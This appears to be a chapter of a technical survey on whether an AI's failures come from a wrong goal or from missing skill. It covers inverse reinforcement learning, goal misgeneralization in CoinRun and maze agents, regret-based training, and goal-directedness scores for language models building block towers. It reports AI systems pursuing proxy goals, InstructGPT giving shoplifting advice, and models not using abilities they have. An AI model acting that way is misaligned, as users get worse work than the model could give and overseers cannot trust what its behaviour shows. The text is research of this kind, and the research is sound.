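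Past behavior is more informative when the new situation resembles much of the training data. To find the lowest possible gap, the observer adds the share of patients who had the relevant blood pressure and recovered with treatment 1 to the share who had it and did not recover with treatment 0, then subtracts 1. Suppose 95% of the training patients had that blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for 90% of them and treatment 0 for 30%. The lowest possible gap is then 0.855 + 0.665 − 1 = 0.52, so a grounded AI with the intended objective must prefer treatment 1. If the AI chose treatment 0, at least one of the assumptions must be false. Observing the AI in several training environments can also narrow the range.

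### Recovering beliefs from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behavior and a model of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead infer the environment model from the agent's behavior and goals. They give the agent many goals, each with two ways to succeed, and observe which way the agent pursues.

For example, suppose the corridor is slippery, and an attempt to move right from the middle works 70% of the time. The designers ask the robot to make ten such attempts, and to choose beforehand whether to aim for more than k successes or at most k. A robot that knows the odds will aim for more than k when k is 6 or lower, and for at most k when k is 7 or higher. The value of k at which it switches shows the probability it is acting on.

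Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate must be close to the real probability P if the agent is good at goals with many steps:

|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is 0.7, n is 50 and δ is 4%, the estimate is within about 9 percentage points. Competence across enough goals therefore rules out badly wrong beliefs about what the agent's actions lead to. The exception is an agent that only aims at the next step, because its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

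A version of the method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The corridor robot is a bad subject for this method because it fails at every goal that requires going left. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model even if it is wrong, and could expose a false belief about what a move does. But this works only if the robot adopts the goals the designers set. If it heads for the right-hand end whatever they ask, we can't infer its beliefs from its choices. The proof also covers only environments the agent can fully observe, so it doesn't apply to a belief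 about where a hidden charger is.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent meets the original requirement. They prove that if an agent chooses its actions from only its current state and goal, and is less than optimal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit below 100% on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore check one action and outcome at a time, using goals that depend on nothing else. For an outcome that passes,

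|estimate − P| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With the same numbers as before, the estimate is within about 2 percentage points instead of 9. But the procedure needs the true probability as an input, because an outcome passes only if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. The designers could use the procedure to check whether the robot acts on something they already know about the corridor. A failed check would not prove that the robot has a false belief, since a robot with the right belief might plan badly.

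### Choosing an experiment that can tell

In perception research, the same ambiguity arises because different combinations of an observer's prior and loss function can produce the same responses. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, developed a way to check before an experiment whether its results could distinguish between such combinations. They specify a simulated person's prior, noise and loss function, then search for other combinations that would produce nearly the same answers. If they find any that are very different from the original, the experiment cannot recover the person's prior, however well the model fits.

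In one task, people see two flashes and then click to reproduce the interval between them. A simulated person did 500 trials with short intervals and 500 with long ones. An analysis of these trials generally recovered the average of the person's prior but made the prior too narrow. This happened because noise in sensing the interval and noise in timing the click have similar effects, so the analysis could attribute too much of the error to one and too little to the other.

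Acerbi and colleagues compared several ways to improve the experiment. Running all 1,000 trials with short intervals helped only slightly. Feedback that led the person to care mainly about being almost exactly right made the results considerably worse. Measuring the noise in the person's clicks separately removed most of the ambiguity. Extra trials help little if the rival explanations predict the same answers, but a separate measurement can rule one of them out. In a second case, speed perception, the analysis recovered the prior fairly reliably without such changes.

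*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes a similar trade-off. A person's answers depend mostly on the ratio of the prior's spread to the sensory noise, so doubling both would barely change the answers. Fixing either one at its true value made the estimate of the other much more accurate.

Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, also warn that different processes can produce the same behavior. But *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* proves that researchers can in principle recover the prior, the noise and the loss function under broad conditions. In practice, they often need data from several levels of noise. In the corridor, it would help to vary the light. A robot that goes right because it expects the charger there should rely on that expectation in the dark and abandon it in good light,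 while one whose objective is to reach the right end should go there in any light.

All these methods assume that the observer makes good use of its prior and loss function. They can separate a false belief from a wrong goal, but they exclude a reversed planner by assumption.

### How do people manage it?

People routinely distinguish incompetence from ill will. If a waiter spills soup on a customer, the other diners usually agree about whether it was an accident, and they don't consider the possibility that the waiter wanted to serve the soup but had a reversed planner. The theorem therefore seems to have little practical importance.

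Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgments and often agree. They reply that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. As evidence that the assumptions are not simply facts anyone can see, they cite disagreements between people. In a study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in a puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

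The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that the everyday judgments are unreliable. People are built alike, so a diner who assumes that a waiter's mind works roughly like their own will usually be right. Diners also know more than what the waiter did, such as that waiters lose tips for spilling soup. These assumptions are less reliable for an AI system, which may not plan or err as people do. A diner who judged the corridor robot by human standards would probably decide that it likes the right end, but would be wrong if its designers had misplaced a minus sign.

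However, engineers can learn more about a robot than diners can about a waiter, because they can read its code, look up what it was trained to do, or retrain it and see what changes. The theorem doesn't cover this evidence, because it concerns an observer who has only the policy. Designers who wrote the planner themselves can look for the minus sign in its code, but a trained network may not have a line of code that contains it.

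A robot that seeks the right end and one that minimizes the opposite reward will do the same thing in every corridor, so either description works for predicting what the robot will do. The choice matters when the inferred reward is reused. If the designers installed it in a new robot with a working planner, one description would send that robot to the charger and the other would send it to the wall.

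## How is goal misgeneralization told apart from a loss of skill?

The designers of the corridor robot could not tell from its behavior whether the wrong sign was in its goal or its planner. It is often easier to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill, because an agent with the wrong goal still acts efficiently, so an observer can look for a goal that its actions serve well. Langosco and colleagues based a formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this idea and trained several agents that seem to meet it.

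### Agents and devices

The definition uses a distinction from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). We can describe a system as an *agent*, by giving the goal it pursues, or as a *device*, by giving a fixed rule for how it responds to what it senses. Both descriptions are always possible, so we ask which one predicts the behavior better. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, and a Go-playing program as an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

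The observer doesn't know in advance which goal or rule to try, and so takes a weighted average over many of each. If τ is the path that the system takes, the two averages, or *mixtures*, are

p_agent(τ) = Σ P(goal) × P(τ | goal)

p_device(τ) = Σ P(rule) × P(τ | rule)

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if, in a new environment, it earns a low reward and its paths are on average more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. If the reward is low and the paths are on average more probable under the device mixture, the policy shows a capability failure.

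Both mixtures allow for slips. An agent takes the best action for its goal most of the time and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If exactly one of four actions is best at every step, the probability of a path of T steps that includes k best actions is

P(τ | goal) = (1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. For 8 best actions out of 10, this is 1 in 4,455. A system that moved at random would take the same path with a probability of about 1 in a million, so a fairly clumsy agent can still look much more like an agent than like a random walker. In one of the examples from Orseau and colleagues, a system took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the calculation still favored an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. It favored a device for a system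 that ran in circles and for one that turned whenever it met a wall.

### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition in a maze on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were to reach any one of the accessible squares, all with equal weight. The devices could respond only to their last move and the type of square in front of them, so they had no way of knowing where they were. The researchers then generated four kinds of path:

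- **Familiar:** The target is in its usual place, and the policy takes the shortest path to it.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** The target has moved, and the policy takes the shortest path to the old place.
- **Capability failure:** The policy knows only one route from one starting point. It starts somewhere else and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it stumbles on the route and follows it.
- **Robust:** The target has moved, and the policy takes the shortest path to the new place.

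The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. The last column shows how likely the system is to be an agent if both descriptions start out equally likely.

| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
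| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies all four correctly, but by very different margins. The misgeneralizing path is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture, while the odds that the failed policy is a device are only 14 to 1. Fifty rolls of a four-sided die would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, so the device mixture describes the failed policy's wandering about as well as chance does. Calling that policy a device means little more than that no listed goal explains its path.

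The test was also easy because the researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, and the misgeneralizing policy took a shortest path to a square on the list of goals.

### Choosing the candidates

The result depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. Each added goal that doesn't fit the path reduces the weight on those that do. The misgeneralizing policy would stop looking like an agent if the list of goals were about 8 million times as long and none of the added goals fit. That is a lot of goals for a grid, but not for a video game where a goal could involve any combination of objects and places.

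A list of candidate goals can also leave out the right one. Orseau and colleagues describe a system that heads for one balloon and then turns back for another. If the calculation considers only single, constant goals, the agent mixture scores 92.1 and the device mixture 64.5. Lower scores mean a better fit, so the system looks like a device. When the calculation allows for changes of goal, the agent mixture scores 30.3. The gridworld test did not allow for such changes, so it could mistake a competent agent that switches goals for one that has lost its skill.

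The observer also has to limit which devices it considers. A device with access to its position could follow the shortest path to the old corner by rote, and would then be an indifferent planner like the one in the corridor. If the observer allows every possible program as a device, describing an agent as a device adds to the description at most the length of an interpreter that turns goals into actions. Restricting devices to simple rules is therefore an assumption about how the system works, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot avoid assumptions of this kind.

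Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. The observer has to know the best action for every goal in every situation. One substitute is to train an agent on each candidate goal and compare its behavior with the system's. Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agents each took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training one agent for each of 400 candidate goals would take about 12,000 hours.

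### A weak agent with the right goal

Langosco and colleagues informally describe a misgeneralizing agent as one that appears to optimize a reward different from the intended one, but their formal definition leaves this condition out. Suppose the intended goal was to reach the balloon and the episode ended after 50 steps. The system that needed 66 steps would earn no reward, but it would still look like an agent. The formal definition would therefore count it as having misgeneralized its goal, even though it was only too slow.

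The definition should therefore also require that the intended goal be an unlikely explanation of the behavior. The observer can check this with the quantities already in the agent mixture:

P(goal | τ) ∝ P(τ | goal) × P(goal)

This takes several episodes, because a single walk to the cheese fits "reach the cheese" and "reach that square" equally well. The gridworld calculation also assumes that the agent knows where everything is, so it doesn't account for false beliefs.

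"Low reward" also needs a reference point. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports what random play earns in Procgen, the set of video games that Langosco and colleagues adapted. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, random play averages 3.28, so an agent that scores 3 hasn't shown any skill. In Heist, a game about collecting keys, trained agents scored 2.88 on new levels, which Keshari could not distinguish from the 3.15 that random play earned. Longer training raised their scores on familiar levels to about twice the random level but didn't help on new ones, which looks like skill that did not carry over.

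A score well below random play may mean that an agent has the wrong goal, as it did for the agent that followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order, but it may also mean that the agent is stuck. In the game Miner, agents that chose their actions according to their learned probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels, about five times as much as random play. When the same networks always took their most probable action, they scored 0.60, about half as much as random play. Keshari suggests that they may have kept repeating a failing move that random play would eventually have escaped. A very low score is therefore good evidence of a wrong goal only if the agent is not stuck.

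### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues proposed a goal for each agent they trained on games and checked whether the agent's behavior fit that goal, rather than computing the mixtures.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun in which the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The paper counted an episode as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer.

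The agent still picked up some coins, perhaps because they were in its way. To check, the researchers calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin. Their agents earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that they had been collecting coins by accident.

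The agent could have been aiming to move right or to reach the end wall, since both lead to the same place in every ordinary level. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "move to the wall".

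However, the more exactly "move right" describes the agent's behavior, the more the agent resembles a device following a fixed rule. "Hold right and jump when something is in the way" requires no goal, much like the rule of the system that turned at walls. A level where the agent must go left before it can get further right could distinguish a goal from a fixed rule. An agent with the goal of getting as far right as possible should take the detour, while an agent following the fixed rule would get stuck.

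The maze experiments show more about how closely a goal has to match the training reward. The researchers trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the upper right corner, rather than always in the corner itself, and used a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained on larger regions found the cheese more often in mazes where it could be anywhere, but location kept influencing them until the region was quite large.

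During training in a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. Its skill mostly carried over, but whether its goal did depends on what the designers wanted, because nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if they assume the agent was supposed to collect lines.

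Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger experiment of this kind. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain color and shape, most of them on one object and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, such that

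P(agent reaches A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. If the agents had lost their skill and were bumping into objects by accident, the scores would have been right only about half the time. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did, whereas color mattered more for the agent that preferred the yellow gem. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so an agent's wrong goal may be left over from earlier training.

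In the last game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent showed both kinds of failure. It had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This fits a goal of collecting keys. But the agent also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show what it is already carrying. Mistaking those pictures for keys in the maze is a failure of perception, even if a goal of collecting keys leads to the mistake.

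### Was the agent able to do the intended task?

Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, the one from Shah and colleagues requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. The model must also fail at the intended goal while behaving consistently with some other goal. Because the definition does not use a reward function or mixtures, it also applies to systems that did not learn by reinforcement.

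The definitions disagree about some agents:

| Behavior in a new maze | Langosco and colleagues | The same, but the goal must differ | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner; could reach the cheese after a little tuning | Misgeneralized goal | Misgeneralized goal | Misgeneralized goal |
| Goes to the corner; could not reach the cheese even after a little tuning | Misgeneralized goal | Misgeneralized goal | Capability failure |
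| Heads for the cheese but is too slow; a little tuning does not help | Misgeneralized goal | Capability failure | Capability failure |
| Wanders | Capability failure | Capability failure | Capability failure |

The agent in the second row has a wrong goal and also lacks a skill. Under the extra condition, this counts as a capability failure, which hides the wrong goal. If its developers then teach it the skill, it will still go to the corner.

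The phrase "some other goal" also needs a limit on what counts as a goal, because any behavior is consistent with the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task on which the model does almost as well as possible. They rely on judgment to decide which tasks are trivial, much as Langosco and colleagues let the observer choose the candidate goals.

One example comes from a language model called Gopher. Its prompt contained ten sample conversations in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknown variables, then evaluated an expression containing them. When researchers gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was and then answered 8. It could do the arithmetic, so a learned goal of asking something before answering explains the needless question better than a lack of skill does.

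Another example is harder to classify. An agent earns rewards by cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. As it got better at cutting, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a goal of cutting trees as fast as possible. But the agent had never before been skilled enough to run out of trees, so it may not have known what would happen. It also took a long time to learn to hold back, which casts some doubt on whether it was capable of sustainable cutting by their own test.

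### When the two goals come apart

An observer can learn about an agent's goal only in situations where the intended goal and its rival require different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this condition precisely, calling the rival a *proxy goal* and each maze a *level*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of optimal on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C.

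Testing an agent on both kinds of level separates the two failures. A loss of skill should lower its reward even in new mazes with the cheese in the corner. An agent with the wrong goal should do well in those mazes, but when the cheese is elsewhere, it should earn little of the intended reward and a lot of the proxy reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the second pattern in agents that had rarely trained on levels that distinguish the two rewards.

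Ordinary training can provably leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this agent. If every maze the agent later faces is distinguishing, with C at 0.5, it may lose more than 0.5 points per maze.

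Their alternative is to minimize the worst regret instead of maximizing the average reward:

minimize over policies [maximum over mixes of levels (expected regret)]

An adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from an optimal policy, is largest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is outside the corner, so it trains on more and more of these mazes until it learns to go to the cheese. In theory, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum for this objective is also within 0.01 of the best possible reward on any mix of the levels. This guarantee covers lost skill as well as wrong goals, so the method addresses both but doesn't show which one an agent had. It also requires that training can include levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and that the reward in those levels is correct.

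Agents trained in the ordinary way needed about 10% of training levels to be distinguishing to learn the intended goal in a corner maze and a game of keys and chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% in the corner maze, and the best one still learned the intended goal in all three environments when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

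The researchers gave that method an advantage by supplying the exact optimal reward for each level, which they computed separately. Another version instead used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained on the level, and with keys and chests it did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely does well by luck on a level with few chests, so its best past result is far below the true optimum and its regret looks small. The adversary then passes over the levels the agent most needs. An observer who used the same estimate to diagnose errors would wrongly conclude that little more reward was possible on a level where the agent was wasting its time on keys.

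### When training cannot separate the goals

Regret-based training cannot help if no available level distinguishes between the goals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues study this case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. They say the goals diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for one is very bad for the other.

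When the training environment does not distinguish the right goal from a wrong one, an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere is also optimal for the right goal in training, so no training score can rule it out. A training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in training may therefore produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, but there it is an observer, rather than the training process, that fails to single out a goal. This proves only that the wrong goal is possible. Real training methods are biased toward some solutions, and these biases may lead to the intended goal or away from it.

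Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more strictly than the earlier papers. The agent must be optimal for the intended goal throughout training, and in the new situation it must be optimal for a different goal and very bad at the intended one. This definition excludes the slow agent with the right goal, but it also excludes almost every trained agent, including the one that went to the yellow gem and occasionally got stuck.

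In a maze, an agent with the wrong goal can end up in a different place from one that lacks skill, but in a model that answers questions, both problems can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. All the training labels are right, so "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same score. The model then sees code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If it has learned the second goal, it will call the code correct, but so will a model that tries to judge the code and isn't skilled enough to find the bug.

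### Cases built to show the effect

Most of these experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but provide little evidence of how often it does. Langosco and colleagues chose training levels in which a simple proxy matched the reward, then changed the levels so that it no longer did. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the effect. In 2023, Hadshar found only demonstrations and no evidence of real-world harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin as its illustration.

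Shah and colleagues did find two examples that nobody had designed to show goal misgeneralization. One is the agent that followed its partner. The other, which they call only a possible example, is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting, perhaps because it had learned to be informative when answering harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. In that case the model's goal matched its training and the fault lay in the reward. Checking how the model scores on the reward separates these explanations, because it would score well if the reward was badly chosen and poorly if the model had misgeneralized.

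Shah and colleagues suggest measuring how common goal misgeneralization is by changing features that stayed fixed during training and counting how often the change exposes a wrong goal. Brown and Young have done something similar for colors and shapes in small mazes. They also used a model with only a few parameters to predict an agent's choices from its training history, and the predictions held for kinds of training they had not used to fit the model.

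## How can a model be measured against its own abilities instead of perfection?

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization depends on whether a model is capable of the intended task, which they treat as a yes-or-no question. But many tasks allow degrees of success, so a model that does fairly well may be doing all it can, or it may have ability that it isn't using. Regret doesn't distinguish these cases because it compares the model with a perfect solver.

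Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are random numbers between 5 and 10 cm. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. A solver that knew every height would build towers averaging 17.5 cm. The model's towers average 16.2 cm, so its regret is 1.3 cm. If this model could have reached 17.0 cm by measuring as well as it can, only 0.5 cm of the regret comes from a lack of skill, and the other 0.8 cm is unused ability:

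regret = (perfect score − model's own best) + (model's own best − actual score)

Another model might also average 16.2 cm because it measures so badly that it cannot do better. It would have the same regret but no unused ability.

The model's own best score is a *capability-conditioned benchmark*, the best performance possible for a system with a given measured level of skill. Another example is the score of an ideal observer with the same sensitivity as observer B, who said "tumor" on slight evidence. But researchers have no formula like the one for d′ to calculate a language model's skill at building towers, so they have to estimate it from simpler tasks.

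### Scoring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score. They call it *goal-directedness*, the extent to which a model uses its capabilities for the goal in its instructions:

goal-directedness = (model's average score − random play's average) / (model's own best average − random play's average)

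In the example, random play earns 15.0, the model's predicted best is 17.0 and it earns 16.2:

(16.2 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.6

The model that measures badly scores 1, because it does as well as its skill allows. A score of 0 means that a model does no better than random play, and a score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated its capability. Without subtracting the random average, the first model would score 16.2 / 17.0, or 95%, which sounds like nearly full effort even though stacking two blocks without measuring anything would score 88%.

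### Building with blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested models on four tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each task breaks down into simpler ones, which they also tested separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Thinking of possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
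| Plan and execute | Choose a division and build the towers | The same, plus building towers to order |
| Combined | Do all this, starting from noisy measurements | All of the above |

The typical error of a measurement is 10% of the block's height. If a model measures a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block once each, it will get them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than 1%. The instructions mention that repeated measurements help and are unlimited. In the building tasks, the simulation replaces 20% of the model's moves with random ones and sometimes interrupts with an excerpt from Wikipedia.

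To predict a model's own best score at information gathering, Everitt and colleagues ran a simulation with its errors from the simpler task:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's actual runs.
2. For each block, pick at random one of the errors the model made when estimating a height was its only task, and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks with the highest estimates.
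4. Record the true height of the tower they make.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose the blocks are 9.2, 8.4 and 8.0 cm tall and the errors are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.3. The estimates are then 9.1, 7.9 and 8.3, so the simulated model stacks the first and third blocks. Its tower is 17.2 cm tall, but the tallest possible is 17.6 cm. The benchmark therefore includes the mistakes that the model makes even when it concentrates on measuring.

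The other simulations work the same way but include more kinds of error. For instance, a model dividing blocks may overlook the best division, and models missed a larger share of the possible divisions when there were more blocks. The simulation of this task is limited to as many divisions as the model listed, and then adds the model's errors in judging their heights and picking the best.

### Results from spring 2025

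Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the simulation's replies.

Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest but seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, though the gap was too small to be certain. Several models reached full goal-directedness on the cognitive effort task, where they only had to think and state an answer. On the plan and execute task, no model built perfect towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost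 perfectly when told what to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose what to build, so their scores were lower.

The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

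A sensible solver measures short blocks once and concentrates on the tall ones, so taking fewer measurements isn't always a sign of low effort. In one four-block run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured two blocks four times each and the other two once, and built the tallest possible tower. The goal-directedness score depends on the tower's height, not the number of measurements, so it doesn't penalize a model just for measuring less.

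The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. Part of this agreement may come from the design, since the tasks share many of the same simpler tasks. In a more independent check, a tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. The models' tendency to rebuild matched their goal-directedness, except for the Gemini models.

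### Trouble combining skills

A low score could also mean that a model has the individual skills but cannot combine them. The score would then reflect a missing ability, and calling it *goal-directedness* would be misleading.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures by AI agents, reports that agents that get most individual steps right frequently fail the whole task. Some of these failures occur because errors accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will finish without a mistake only 36% of the time. A simulation built from separate errors can account for this accumulation, but it misses any extra difficulty that appears only when the steps are combined.

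In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found such a difficulty in a very simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied all the knowledge and the plan, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. A model that was 99% accurate at every turn would have a better than even chance of completing 68 turns without an error. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

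To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation explains part of the decline. The more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became. Larger models were just as susceptible to these errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not. A benchmark based on the first turn would give the models a low goal-directedness score on this task, even though nothing suggests that they were holding back.

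Everitt and colleagues checked whether the length of the conversation could explain their results. They led the Gemini models through the simpler tasks one at a time in a single conversation, then asked for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task unaided, so length is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. But the researchers also told the models what to do next, so a model that loses track of its plan would pass this check and still fail the full task.

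The encouragement experiment is better evidence of unused ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when a line in the prompt told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when a line told it that its answer didn't matter. Neither line contains information about how to build a tower. However, the encouraged model still performed far below its predicted best, and trouble combining skills could explain the remaining gap.

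Researchers could settle the question for measuring by telling the model to measure every block nine times before stacking anything. If its towers then reached the predicted height, it already had the ability. If it took the measurements and still stacked the wrong blocks, it would have trouble using its measurements. The results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are harder to interpret, because nothing as simple as skipped measurements explains why they built worse when they also had to plan.

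Researchers can also test several skills during the task instead of beforehand. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) does this for models that keep a written counter while processing items. When the researchers inserted blocks of extra text, the models' counting deteriorated far more than their processing of each item. A single score for the whole task would have hidden this difference.

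### Unused ability and other objectives

Even when a low score reflects unused ability, it doesn't show that the model is pursuing another objective. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the instructions. They note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring.

In the opening example, suppose the model gives up 0.8 cm of height and saves 20 measurements. This would be optimal if avoiding each measurement were worth 0.04 cm of height to the model. Resource-rational analysis explains people's errors similarly, by the effort that thinking takes. But a model that always measures each block once, without weighing effort against height, could get the same score. To tell the two apart, researchers could vary how much height a wrong choice loses. Only the model that weighs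 effort should measure more when mistakes lose more height. Associations from training could also interfere with the instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tentatively gives this explanation for why a useless key slightly worsened an agent's route through a maze.

### The Codex criterion

OpenAI researchers had proposed a related test four years earlier for Codex, a model trained on public computer code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, call a model misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, and two further conditions hold:

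- The model is capable of giving the preferred output.
- The model is capable of telling when the user wants that output.

If the model cannot give the preferred output, it is merely incompetent. As in Shah and colleagues' test, the model counts as having a hidden capability if a better prompt or a little further training can bring it out. The model also counts as having the capability if it can do another task that requires it.

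The researchers tested Codex on 158 short programming problems, each with a correct solution. For 30 of them, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One of these buggy solutions was supposed to list the planets between two others but returned nothing if the first planet was farther from the Sun. Codex had to solve each problem after seeing three solved examples, which were either all correct or all buggy. In another version, it saw no examples.

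Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

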